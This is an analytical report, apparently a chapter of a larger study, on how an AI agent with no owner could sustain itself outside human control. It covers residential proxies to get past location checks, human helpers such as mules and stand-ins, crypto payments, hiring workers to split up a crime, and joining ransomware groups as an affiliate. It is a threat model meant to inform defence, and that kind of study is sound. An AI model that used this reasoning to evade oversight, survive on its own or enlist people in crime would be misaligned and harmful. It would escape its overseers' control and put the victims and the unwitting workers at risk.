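Layer3 Intel, a company that tracks proxies, reports in *Measuring the NetNut takedown* that the number of addresses available through NetNut each hour fell by more than 99% in about 60 hours. It then checked whether addresses seen on NetNut in its last two days appeared on rival networks within two weeks. About 79% did, compared with 86% in a comparison period in June, when NetNut was still running. Layer3 Intel applied the June rates to all 33 million addresses from NetNut's final month and estimated that the takedown had removed only about 1.06 million from the market.

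That estimate is probably too low because the comparison misses the loss of devices that worked only with NetNut. Their addresses would not normally have appeared on a rival network in June either. Layer3 Intel's data are also unaudited, and it accuses Google of choosing targets to protect its search business. But its main finding agrees with what Google saw after the action against IPIDEA: a takedown can cripple one seller while much of the supply remains available from others.

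It is very hard for an outsider to check a claim that device owners consented, mainly because proxy sellers share devices. IPinfo found that about nine in ten IPIDEA addresses were also available from supposed competitors. Layer3 Intel found 28% of NetNut's addresses on Bright Data's network after the takedown, although Bright Data says its device owners opt in. This overlap doesn't prove that Bright Data used hacked televisions, because a home may contain two apps with different SDKs, and some internet providers put many customers behind one address.

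On 2 November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of over 1.3 million television boxes sold with software that secretly rented out their owners' internet connections, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Two days later, the same site reported that several White House staff had devices whose internet connections strangers could rent.

### What an ownerless agent would gain

An agent could use a residential proxy to visit websites that block data centres, open accounts without looking like a program on a rented server, and get past some of the location checks that hosts run on new customers. This could make a real difference to whether an agent can support itself by earning money on other people's platforms.

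The agent would still need a computer elsewhere, because the home device only passes on traffic. It also couldn't rely on any particular home, since about 90% of addresses in the study by Mi and colleagues stopped relaying within 15 minutes. This turnover makes it hard for a website to block the agent by address, but it also makes the connection poorly suited to running anything that others need to reach.

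Cost also limits how much an agent could use proxies. Mi and colleagues paid at least $15 per gigabyte to proxy services that charged by volume. At that price, an agent that opened 1,000 web pages a day, at 2.5 MB each, would pay $37.50 a day, compared with the $24 a day estimated earlier for running it. Prices have changed since 2017, and an agent could save money by using the proxy only where it had to.

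A provider would also have to accept the agent as a customer. Luminati and Oxylabs require video calls with all customers and forbid reselling, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). But these checks can fail if a reseller gets through. In 2017, Mi and colleagues bought access to Luminati's devices through another company, IAPS Security, which accepted Bitcoin and did no background check.

### Could pooled home computers run the model?

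Relaying traffic takes very little computing, and most of the devices in these networks are weak. Some television boxes might run the small models in Zhou and Freeman's experiments, but an agent would have to break into them first.

People also lend strangers their computers' processing power. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, passed an exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) in 2020, making it faster than any single supercomputer at the time. It reached that total by giving each computer a separate piece of work to finish in its own time. A language model split across computers in different homes can't work that way, because the computers have to exchange data for every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces.

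Petals is a research project that splits large models between volunteers' graphics cards. In 2022 its developers reported a speed of about one token per second for a model with 176 billion parameters. At that speed, a task that required 50,000 tokens would take about 14 hours.

Paid schemes such as Salad, which rents out gamers' graphics cards, mostly avoid this delay by giving each customer whole machines. A top gaming card can read about 1,000 GB per second from its own memory. A compressed 30-billion-parameter model takes up 15 GB, and a standard design has to read all of it for each token, so the card could produce at most about 65 tokens per second and finish the same task in about 13 minutes. A thousand such cards could run a thousand copies of a small model, but they would be a poor substitute for the closely connected processors that a trillion-parameter model needs.

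### Is it consent if you don't know for whom?

Folding@home's volunteers know who is using their computers and why. People who install proxyware for pay may understand that strangers will use their internet connection, but they can't know which ones. If the company paying them sells through resellers, it may not know either.

Consent can still be meaningful despite this ignorance. People who run relays for Tor, a network that hides its users' identities, also agree to pass on strangers' traffic without knowing what it is for. Many do so because they think anonymity is valuable. Someone who understood the risks of proxyware could reasonably make the same choice for money.

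Few people can tell what they are agreeing to. A sentence about "sharing unused bandwidth" doesn't mention fraud or access to other devices in the home. The person who installs an app on the family television also accepts the risk for everyone else in the house. Layer3 Intel argues that consent is no longer valid after resale through a supplier that the seller cannot control. That goes too far if the user knowingly agreed to resale, but a seller that can't trace its supply can't tell whether the user did.

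If some of these people learned they were helping an ownerless agent and removed the software, it would hardly affect the agent, because the gateway would pick another home.

### What has worked

Blocking proxy apps can disconnect many homes at once. Google's protection for Android automatically disables apps that contain IPIDEA's or NetNut's SDKs, but it doesn't cover the cheap television boxes that run unofficial versions of Android. Amazon bans proxy apps and Roku reportedly blocks them, according to Spur's *Nearly Half of LG Smart TV Apps Are Laced with Proxies*. KrebsOnSecurity reported in July 2026 that LG planned to suspend such apps too. Developers can still use the SDKs elsewhere if one store bans them.

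There is less evidence that warnings work. Google advises people to avoid apps that pay for unused bandwidth, but nobody seems to have measured whether the advice changes what they install. Krebs points out that most people have no easy way to tell which device in their home is relaying traffic. Synthient, a company that tracks proxies, has a web page where people can check whether their IP address has appeared in the Kimwolf botnet, but the page can't identify the device.

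Seizing a service's domains and control servers has had the fastest effect, as NetNut's collapse showed. Resellers limit how long the effect lasts, and Google now says it has to target several connected providers together. Websites can also act without waiting for a takedown. Layer3 Intel found that Google Search had begun giving extra tests to visitors from known proxy addresses when their browsers had no history. If other large sites did the same, a home address would be worth less to an agent, whichever company had sold it, but some members of the household would also have to solve the tests.

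## Who would lend an AI agent a name, a bank account or a pair of hands?

A home internet address makes an agent seem to be connecting from an ordinary household, but a bank, an employer or a website may still ask who is using it, and an ownerless agent cannot truthfully name a person. Many criminals have a similar problem, and they pay other people to lend a name, open an account or turn up in person.

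### Why banks and employers want a person

Banks want an identified person to authorise any payment they can't reverse, for example by signing for it at a counter, so that they can hold that person responsible for it. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, trace this to an American rule that limits a consumer's loss from electronic theft to $50. If customers could easily make untraceable, irreversible payments, any of them could move their savings to a secret account, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks also check official documents before they open an account.

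Employers need to know whom they are paying, for tax and sanctions purposes, and whom they are letting into their computer systems. Online platforms mostly want to stop one person from opening thousands of accounts, so many accept a phone number instead of a passport.

People who help others past these checks usually fill one of the roles below, and some fill several.

| Role | What the person provides | What can give it away |
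|---|---|---|
| Money mule, who receives money and passes it on | A bank account and a signature | A theft victim's complaint; money that leaves soon after it arrives |
| Seller or renter of accounts | An account that has already passed a check | Signs that a stranger is using it; many accounts tied to the same equipment |
| Stand-in, who passes a check for someone else | A face, a voice or identity documents | A new colleague who isn't the person from the interview; one address behind many names |

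### Why thieves run short of mules

A thief who uses a stolen bank password to transfer money can't easily keep it, because the bank will reverse the transfer. Many thieves therefore recruit a mule, often by offering a work-from-home job. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad. When the victim complains, the bank takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The victim loses nothing, and the mule loses the $8,100 that the thief received.

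Florêncio and Herley argue that mules are much scarcer than stolen passwords, and that this limits how much thieves can steal. One network of hijacked computers collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most handled only one transfer. At that rate, thieves would have needed about 300,000 mules a year to use every password from this network. Criminals also offered stolen passwords for 5% or less of the money in the accounts, which suggests that getting the money out was harder than getting the passwords.

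The prices are weak evidence because they come from advertisements, and nobody had published an observed sale. Florêncio and Herley also accept that banks' fraud detection could be the real limit. According to *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012), Krebs also objected that the main victims are small and medium-sized businesses, so mules are not the only people who lose money. That weakens the claim about who loses money, but thieves who rob a business still need a way to get the money out. In five thefts from businesses and charities that Florêncio and Herley cite from Krebs's reporting, banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million taken. All of this predates the spread of instant payments and cryptocurrency, which have given thieves other ways to move money beyond a bank's reach.

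Mules are also hard to manage. In an earlier paper, *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley explain that a mule's account is useful only until a victim notices the theft, so the thief wants to send as much as possible through it. But a large sum may tempt the mule to keep it, and a rapid series of payments alerts the bank. The bank can then ask the banks that sent the money whether their customers authorised it.

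An agent that earned its money honestly would avoid some of these problems. Nobody would report a theft, so the bank would have no payments to reverse, and a borrowed account might last for years. The agent would still have to trust the account holder. If a helper took 10% of the agent's monthly income for passing on the rest, keeping one whole month's income would bring in as much as ten months' commission. A purely selfish helper who expected the arrangement to last less than ten months would therefore do better to steal. Mules often pass the money on because they think they have a real job, but a helper who knows that the client is an ownerless agent also knows that it can't sue.

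A sympathizer might be a better choice, because someone who helps out of conviction has less reason to steal. That person could also pass a bank's identity check with genuine documents.

### What a verified account costs

Many websites text a code to new users to check that they have a phone. Other businesses sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduces an index, built at the University of Cambridge, that tracks the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

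Over the year to July 2025, the average price of a code was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, calls the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). They would be trivial for an agent too, since 100 codes at the American average would cost $26, about what the agent in the earlier estimate spends to run for a day.

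A code doesn't always produce a working account. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. The team attributes much of the difference to the type of number, because platforms now recognise and block numbers that companies issue in bulk for business use.

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo identification rules, and they suggest that regulating SIM cards elsewhere could discourage fake accounts. In April 2025 Britain became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, which hold thousands of cards for registering such accounts. Russia has since banned people from registering accounts for others. By September 2025 sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers, but sellers in Russia could still offer foreign ones. An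 agent that needed an account on a global platform could probably use a number from whichever country was cheapest.

A phone code shows only that somebody could read a message sent to that number. An agent could use one to join a social network, but not to pass a bank's check of official documents or satisfy an employer who wanted to see a passport.

### Christina Chapman's laptop farm

North Korea's remote-worker scheme is the closest human precedent for an AI agent with a job. North Korean programmers pose as Americans to get jobs at American companies and send their wages to the regime. Like an agent, they can do the work from anywhere but can't apply under their own identity.

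Christina Chapman, who lived in Arizona, supplied much of what the North Korean workers lacked. According to Schneier on Security's *First Sentencing in Scheme to Help North Koreans Infiltrate US Companies* (2025), companies posted laptops for their new employees to her home, where she kept them between October 2020 and October 2023. The workers used the laptops from abroad, which made it seem that they were in the United States. Chapman also passed their pay through her own accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Woman Gets Eight Years for Part in $17m North Korean Scheme* reports that she sent another 49 devices overseas, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

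The scheme used 68 stolen American identities and deceived 309 American companies and two foreign ones. It brought in about $17.1 million, or roughly $55,000 per company. The employers included a television network, a car maker and an aerospace manufacturer. WYSU (2025) reports that the workers also tried and failed to get jobs at two government agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

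Investigators who raided Chapman's home in 2023 found more than 90 laptops, with notes showing which company and false identity each belonged to, according to The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm*. Gerut (2025) writes that Chapman claimed not to have known what she was part of, but the notes make that hard to believe. She pleaded guilty to wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft in February 2025, and in July a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. The judge also ordered her to give up $284,000 meant for the North Koreans and to pay $176,850, which Fortune (2025) says was what she had charged them. Her fees were therefore about 1% of what the scheme earned.

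Security Boulevard's *U.S. Woman Sentenced to 8.5 Years* (2025) describes her sentence as part of a widening US Justice Department campaign. That November the department announced guilty pleas by five more people who had helped such workers.

Chapman's case shows how much one helper can do. Each employer dealt only with its own laptop and its own supposed employee, so only someone who saw her home or bank records could easily have noticed the pattern. An AI agent that could do the programming would need a similar helper to receive the laptop and wages, and perhaps someone to stand in for it in video interviews. One helper could serve many copies of the agent at once. But an agent with no owner would have to find and keep that helper without the government support the North Korean workers had.

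### What happens when agents try to hire people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks such as taking photographs or delivering parcels. An agent can post a task itself, without a person filling in a form. By July the site claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The sign-ups show that many people are willing to work for software, or at least curious about it, but they are little evidence of demand for that work.

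For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 task listings visible on 20 February. Ninety-nine had come through channels meant for software. People can use those channels too, so this doesn't prove that agents wrote the listings. Some were posted in quick succession, though, including 20 from one account with a median gap of 28 seconds.

The listings offered places for 12,049 workers, since one listing can ask hundreds of people to do the same thing. The study gives conflicting figures for how many places were filled, but even the higher one is only about 2.4%. Applicants outnumbered filled places by at least 100 to one. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 showed no worker hired. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, did it and sent proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. In Ars Technica's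 *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter also earned nothing.

Demand still looked low at the end of May. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) found 779 genuine task listings, all on RentAHuman except one on a rival site, Human Pages, and found none on a third site. Clients had already cancelled 404 of the listings. Labels on the sites linked only 72 to an agent or bot, and these were posted under 20 displayed names. The searches missed some listings, and a cancelled task may still have led to paid work elsewhere, so these counts don't measure how many jobs people finished.

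Some of the early tasks look like jokes or advertising. One asked for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man called David outside a club in Barcelona, and two others offered about a million dollars each. Wilkins, in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?*, sees the same pattern in the site's best-known hires. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, people write some of the requests. A researcher quoted by The Debrief argues that people also build the agents, tell them what to post and pay the workers. On that view, RentAHuman is mostly a freelance site with an extra layer of software.

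The company Rentahuman says its service now has real uses, including collecting data for AI and robotics firms and helping to run an AI-managed laundromat. Those claims may well be true, but the agents in such projects have owners who pay the bills. None of these sources describes an ownerless agent hiring anyone.

People on the site do apply for work that should worry them. Mehta and Deshkumar found eight listings related to creating accounts for others and four seeking someone to stand in for another person at work. One of the stand-in jobs covered every interview and the daily team meetings, and a related listing drew 72 applications. But this demand is older than AI agents. Earlier research they review found that about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance site, involved some kind of abuse.

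### A crime in harmless pieces

Joshua Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, thinks agents could use such workers to organise crimes. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) compares the agent to the planner in a heist film, who tells each team member only what they need to know. One worker might rent a van and another drive it to an address. Both tasks are legal and ordinary, and neither worker would learn what the van was for.

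English law has long dealt with people who use others in this way. In an old case that Krook describes, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, not knowing it was poisoned. The court convicted him of the child's murder but did not convict her. Lawyers call someone in her position an "innocent agent", and courts hold the person who planned the crime responsible.

If the planner is an AI agent, this rule leaves nobody to punish, because the law doesn't treat software as a person with intentions. The agent's user may have wanted something legal, and its developer may not have foreseen the crime. Krook works through five scenarios and counts 20 possible findings about users, agents, developers and workers. Only one makes somebody clearly liable, a user who asked for the crime. In ten others, liability depends on what the person knew, intended or neglected.

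If the agent had no identifiable user, Krook points out, the workers might be the only people the police could find, which would create pressure to blame them. Ignorance of the crime would still protect them in principle, but a worker who suspected a crime and chose not to ask might be treated as having known. Like Schneier, Krook compares an agent to a dangerous animal. He suggests making whoever releases an agent liable for the harm it does after escaping, though investigators would first have to find that person.

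Krook identifies a real legal problem, but the practical threat is less certain. He gives examples of AI systems helping people plan attacks and of agents breaking rules, but none of an agent hiring several strangers for separate parts of a crime. Splitting up a plan also creates more chances to fail. If a plan needed five workers, and each had an 80% chance of doing their part properly and on time, it would succeed only about a third of the time. An agent could hire spares, but each one is another person who may become suspicious and another payment to trace.

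The tasks may also be easier to connect than Krook's comparison with a film suggests. Each worker sees one task, but if the agent posts them all from one account, the marketplace's staff can see them together. To prevent this, the agent would need several accounts, preferably on several sites.

### Doing without a bank

An agent whose customers paid in cryptocurrency could cover some of its costs without a mule's bank account. Some hosts accept cryptocurrency, as CyberBunker did and the sellers on Akash do. According to heise online, RentAHuman can also pay workers through a cryptocurrency wallet, which leaves the worker to convert the money.

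Earning the money is harder, because most companies pay wages and invoices into bank accounts and most customers don't own cryptocurrency. Even on RentAHuman, 278 of the 303 listings in February had prices in dollars and only 13 in cryptocurrency. An agent that avoided banks would have less work to choose from and might struggle to meet the revenue condition described earlier. A person who lent it an account would give it more options, but could also keep the money, lose interest in helping or go to the police.

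An agent with a cryptocurrency income would probably do best to use people rarely, and only for things it couldn't buy any other way. Someone who opens one account with genuine documents may be more useful to it than dozens of people doing odd jobs.

### What should a helper notice?

People who lend an account or a name can often tell that something is wrong, even if they don't know what. Receiving money from strangers and quickly sending most of it abroad is not a normal job. Florêncio and Herley describe mule recruiters who insist that every payment is urgent, and banks that make customers sign a statement that they aren't forwarding money for anyone else. Being asked to attend interviews under another name, with "discretion and confidentiality at all times", is a fairly clear warning, as is having dozens of labelled laptops at home.

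Noticing that the client is an AI agent is much harder. In RentAHuman's own data, 300 of the 303 February listings were marked as posted by a human, including every one that came through the channels for software. Even a worker who knew the client was an agent would have no easy way to find out whether anyone owned it, and the agent could invent an employer if asked.

Krook expects courts to develop a duty of care for people who work for agents, so that someone who accepted a huge transfer from one without checking could be negligent. That duty seems reasonable for people who lend a bank account or an identity, since banks already warn customers about it, but too much to expect of someone paid $10 to photograph a shop. A request for identification is a poor warning sign, because YeckehZaare found that 30.9% of listings wanted proof of who the worker was. Handing it over is also risky, since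 a researcher could download RentAHuman's internal data without a password, according to Artificial Studio (2026), which relays an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*.

The marketplaces are better placed to spot abusive listings. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, which looked for things like requests to create accounts or to move the conversation to another messaging service. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and the researchers had judged 51 of those abusive. The rules would probably do less well in practice, because the researchers tested them on listings they had already studied, and a careful client could reword a request.

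## Would criminals rent or employ an AI agent that nobody owns?

An agent that freelance marketplaces turn away could look for work among criminals, who often hire people they know only by a username. Much of their trade is crime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of criminal tools and skills to other criminals. An agent that is good at only one part of a crime could buy the rest, as human criminals can. Ransomware is the best-documented example, because leaks and a police operation exposed the records of two of the largest groups, Conti and LockBit.

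### How a ransomware group divides the work

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files, making them unreadable without a key that the attackers offer to sell. Many ransomware groups also steal data and threaten to publish it. The developers leave most attacks to affiliates, criminals who use the group's tools and share the proceeds with it.

| Role | Work | Usual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or administrator | Writes the software and runs the group's servers | About 20% of each ransom |
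| Access broker | Sells a way into a victim's network | A price for the access |
| Affiliate | Carries out the attack and usually bargains with the victim | About 80% of the ransom |
| Specialist negotiator | Bargains with victims on the group's behalf | 0.5% to 1% of the ransom at Conti |
| Salaried staff | Program, test, recruit and look after servers | A monthly wage |
| Launderer | Hides where the money came from | No reliable figure |

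In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Ukrainian security researcher published Conti's internal chats. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 168,000 messages and traced the Bitcoin addresses in them. It identified about $78 million in likely ransoms and $31 million in expenses, mostly salaries. The true income was probably much higher, since the analytics company Chainalysis estimated it at $180 million for 2021 alone.

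Conti was organised much like an ordinary company. Its human resources department constantly interviewed recruits, according to Krebs on Security (2022), and Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti ransomware group* mentions physical offices and bonuses. Negotiators earned commission, at a rate given in CyberTalk's *Conti ransomware gang has employee of the month program* (2022). One manager's budget listed 81 people costing $146,294 a month, or about $1,800 each.

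Affiliates earned a share of each ransom instead. At 17 of the 32 known Conti payment addresses that Gray and colleagues examined, the money went immediately to two wallets in an exact ratio. The group's share ranged from 5% to 40% and was most often 20%. LockBit also typically took 20%, so from a $500,000 ransom the group would have received $100,000 and the affiliate $400,000.

### What LockBit's affiliates earned

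In February 2024 an international police operation called Cronos took over LockBit's servers. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports that 194 affiliates had used the service. Of these, 148 had built an attack, 119 had negotiated with a victim, and about 80 seem to have received a ransom. Up to 114 had paid thousands to join and apparently earned nothing. The agency has an interest in discouraging recruits, but the figures come from LockBit's own systems.

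Successful affiliates could earn a lot. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) alleges in its indictment of Dmitry Khoroshev, LockBit's alleged developer, that the group extorted at least $500 million in about four years. Khoroshev allegedly received at least $100 million, which would leave up to $400 million for affiliates. No court has tested these allegations at trial.

LockBit watched its affiliates closely. According to the indictment, Khoroshev could follow their negotiations through the software they used, and he kept a list of each affiliate's victims. He also demanded identity documents from some of them. Police then obtained these records. They left a message on the affiliates' portal addressed to each user by name, according to TechRadar's *LockBit registered nearly 200 "affiliates" over the past two years*.

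When LockBit started again, it also offered a cheaper way to join, through a junior programme with a $777 entry fee. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme using records that a hacker leaked in May 2025. Of the 75 users in the records, 62 were labelled "newbie" and only five "verified". LockBit had created 2,338 Bitcoin addresses for joining fees, but only 12 had received any money. Other people may have paid in Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace.

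### How criminals use AI now

Some criminals already use AI companies' products. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Another sold ransomware to others for $400 to $1,200, and apparently couldn't have written a working version without AI.

Anthropic chose these cases from its own customers' accounts, so they can't show how common such crimes are. The company also benefits from showing that its models are capable and that it catches people who misuse them. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) makes a similar point about security companies, which have reason to present small experiments as a major threat.

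The researchers collected 97,895 discussion threads from public cybercrime forums, dated November 2022 to December 2025, that matched AI-related search terms. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of them, one of whom also read more than 20,000 further discussions. Experienced programmers used AI for routine coding, but beginners gained little from it and did better with ready-made scripts. AI had made the most difference to spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which criminals had already largely automated.

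Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of agents that could run a criminal business, for example by setting up servers, managing hijacked computers or cashing out. They also could not find a market for such agents. They then extended the collection to July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and analysed another 575 threads. From January 2026, forum users widely adopted Claude for ordinary programming. Some also used agents, mainly for dull administrative jobs and running bots.

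These forums are open to anyone, so the study could easily miss what professional groups do in private. Hughes and colleagues are also openly sceptical of stories about AI taking over the world. But they found that AI companies' safeguards do hinder criminals, which they admit is surprising for a paper as critical as theirs.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from posts about fraud on Dread, a dark-web forum. Talk of AI was concentrated in the early stages, where people discuss skills and tools. The two stages where fraudsters commit the fraud and extract the money contained eight events involving AI, out of more than 1,000. AI first came up in those stages 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release, so its use there may still be growing.

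None of this work describes criminals hiring an agent that nobody owned. In the closest recent case, from the summer of 2026, Symantec's decoy caught an agent that criminals had built for themselves.

### Renting its services

A criminal who rented an ownerless agent would get the model, software and computing together. He also wouldn't need an account with an AI company, which could ban him or report him to the police. But the agent might do the work badly or keep a record of his plans, and he would have nobody to hold responsible. He couldn't be sure the police weren't running it, either.

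A criminal could instead download an openly published model and run it himself. Competition from open models has already hurt sellers of "dark AI", chatbots advertised as built for crime. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users mostly asked for free access to these products and seldom reported any success with them. People claiming to be the developers of one well-known chatbot eventually admitted that anybody could get the same results from the open model it used. An earlier study that Hughes and colleagues review found that 212 services offering to get round AI safeguards relied on only eight underlying services.

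An ownerless agent could sell something scarcer if its model had no safeguards and was much better than the free ones. Forum users complain that ways around the leading models' safeguards often stop working within a week, and that the open models they can run themselves are slower and less useful. Some of them would probably pay for a model without either problem.

To keep charging customers, the agent would have to keep its weights secret. If they leaked, customers with suitable hardware could run their own copies and stop paying. An agent that exists because somebody leaked its weights would face this competition from the start. A model good enough to sell at a high price might also need costly data-centre processors.

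Buyers would also have to believe the service was real. Since January 2026, more scammers on the forums have pretended to resell access to Claude, which makes it harder for any new seller of AI to win customers' trust.

### Taking it on as an affiliate

A ransomware group has more to gain from an ownerless agent as an affiliate, because it would pay the agent only if a victim paid. LockBit's records suggest that a group can tolerate many unsuccessful affiliates. Most of LockBit's affiliates apparently earned nothing, but they had paid to join. If an agent paid the $777 joining fee and then achieved nothing, the group would be slightly better off.

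A criminal group might not know that it had recruited an AI agent. Conti's leaked chats contain 463 usernames, and much of the work took place by text message. A demand for identity documents would be an obstacle, but Khoroshev allegedly asked for them only in some cases.

A $400,000 share of a single ransom could keep an agent running for about 45 years at the $730 a month estimated earlier. But only about 41% of LockBit's affiliates seem to have received any ransom, and nobody knows whether an agent would do better. The victim and the police would also have reason to trace the money.

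The group would worry most about the agent attacking the wrong victim. LockBit claimed to forbid attacks in Russia, where Khoroshev lives, but Castaño and colleagues found that its affiliates had attacked a Russian organisation and another Russian-speaking victim. The administrator blamed an infiltrator and offered both victims free tools to recover their files, but they said the tools didn't work. If the Russian authorities wanted to hold somebody responsible, a group could name a human affiliate whose documents it held, but with an ownerless agent the police would have only the group to pursue.

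LockBit didn't always punish its human affiliates. After one of them attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, the group apologised and said it had expelled him, but according to the National Crime Agency he stayed, built another 127 attacks and received several ransoms. A criminal group might also overlook an AI agent's mistakes as long as the agent kept bringing in money.

A criminal group would also have some ways to threaten an ownerless agent. It could cut off the agent's access to the ransomware, withhold the agent's share if the group handled the payment, or report the agent's server to the hosting company. An agent that needed the income to keep running would have reason to comply, at least until it had saved enough. Human affiliates can be disloyal too. One of the leaked chats involves an affiliate who had brought a victim's stolen data with him from a rival group, RansomHub.

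A group that had a capable agent of its own could keep the whole $500,000 ransom, minus the cost of running the agent and buying access, instead of $100,000. It could also choose the targets and switch the agent off. But it would have to pay for failed attempts, whereas an outside affiliate pays for its own. Some groups might therefore run their own agents and still admit outside affiliates, which could include an agent that nobody owned.

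### Working for it

An agent might instead run a criminal operation and hire people for the parts it couldn't do. Conti's history shows that people will work for a boss they have never met, sometimes without knowing what the business is. Its recruiters advertised on ordinary Russian job sites and told some applicants they would be testing computer security for large clients. According to Gray and colleagues, staff wondered why they had to be paid in cryptocurrency and couldn't find out their employer's name.

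Much of Conti's management was routine. Gray and colleagues concluded that the group's most important members were the managers who coordinated the work, paid salaries and approved expenses. An AI agent could plausibly do some of this through text messages, though it would need help to run Conti's physical offices.

Workers would earn a wage but, as Krook pointed out, might be the only people the police could find. If the agent's server went down or somebody froze its wallet, their pay would stop and they would have nobody to ask for the money.

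Experienced criminals would have little reason to accept these terms. Someone with the skills and contacts to help an agent commit crimes could probably set up their own agent and keep the profits. An ownerless agent would more easily recruit people who didn't know what they were part of or couldn't run an agent themselves.

The agent would also need a large criminal income before it could employ a staff like Conti's, because the 81 people in the Conti manager's budget cost about 200 times as much per month as the agent in the earlier estimate. Employees can leak information, too. A disgruntled affiliate published some of Conti's training materials in August 2021, six months before the much larger leak of its chats.

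### Is there a niche for an agent without an owner?

The best argument that criminals would want such an agent is that it would be cheap. It would cost $730 a month to run, well under half the average wage in the Conti manager's budget. If 81 agents could do the work of the 81 people in that budget, the group would save about $87,000 a month. But it would save at least as much by running its own agents, because an ownerless agent would have to charge more than its running costs to pay for new copies. Human labour may also be getting cheaper, since forum users in 2026 complained of falling prices and a shortage of freelance programming work.

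Arrest is a fairly remote danger for many affiliates, which weakens another argument for using an agent, that nobody can arrest it. By May 2024 the United States had charged six LockBit members, including Khoroshev, and two were in custody, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware*. A human partner who is arrested can also refuse to talk, whereas police who seize an agent's server may be able to read its stored messages and payment records.

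An agent might also betray its partners. After the police operation, Khoroshev allegedly offered the authorities his services in return for the names of his competitors. If a developer offered an escaped agent a safe return, as some people have proposed, the agent could have information about criminals to trade.

Other criminals, like bulletproof hosts, would have the most reason to avoid an ownerless agent if governments were hunting it. In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline, and President Biden threatened action against ransomware networks. Three leading criminal forums then banned advertisements for ransomware. The ban didn't end the trade, because a former ransomware leader opened a new forum for it that same month. A notorious agent might likewise lose access to the main markets but still find a few people willing to deal with it.

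An obscure agent would probably find it easier to make money from the simple automated schemes in which Hughes and colleagues found AI most useful, such as spam websites and networks of bots. Some of these bring in only a few hundred dollars a week, but that could cover the $168 a week estimated earlier for running an agent. The agent wouldn't need a criminal to hire it, and it would compete with the people already running such schemes. Many people who run spam websites say their income has been falling since 2024, and some have responded by using AI to produce even more pages.

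## Could an anonymous AI vendor earn trust in underground markets?

An AI agent could run its own spam websites without other criminals' trust, but it would need that trust to sell them something, such as stolen data or code. A buyer who pays for illegal goods and gets nothing can't sue, and neither can a seller whose customer doesn't pay. Criminals have found several partial solutions.

### How cheats drive out honest sellers

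In their 2009 paper *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio examined research on open chat channels where strangers traded stolen card numbers and hacking tools. Traders used the word "ripper" for anyone who took the money and delivered nothing. Herley and Florêncio argued that rippers had turned the channels into a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market where buyers can't tell good products from bad.

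Suppose the goods on offer are worth anything from $0 to $100 to their sellers, spread evenly, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Everything would sell if buyers could see the quality, but they can only judge by the average. At a price of $80, only sellers who value their goods at less than $80 will sell. Those goods are worth $40 on average to their sellers and $60 to buyers, so nobody pays $80. If the price drops to $60, the sellers with better goods leave, and what remains is worth only $45 on average to buyers. At any price *p*, the goods on offer are worth an average of three quarters of *p* to buyers, so the price keeps falling until trade stops.

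The real channels stayed busy, and a second calculation treats cheating there as a tax. Suppose a stolen card number sells for $3.50 and brings in $35 if it is genuine, and buyers want to double their money on average. If *q* is the share of numbers that come from rippers, then

35(1 − *q*) = 7

and *q* is 0.8. Buyers of 1,000 numbers would pay rippers $2,800 and honest sellers $700. This only illustrates the argument, because none of the research that Herley and Florêncio drew on had observed a completed sale. However, one team had found that 22% of the card numbers people posted failed a simple arithmetic check that genuine numbers pass.

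Criminals can avoid the tax by going back to partners who have delivered before. Herley and Florêncio therefore expected gangs and alliances to make most of the money, leaving the open channels to newcomers, cheats and people selling things they couldn't profit from themselves. An agent without contacts would start as one of the newcomers.

### Ratings, deposits and escrow

Later markets added protections that the chat channels mostly lacked.

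| Device | How it protects traders | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
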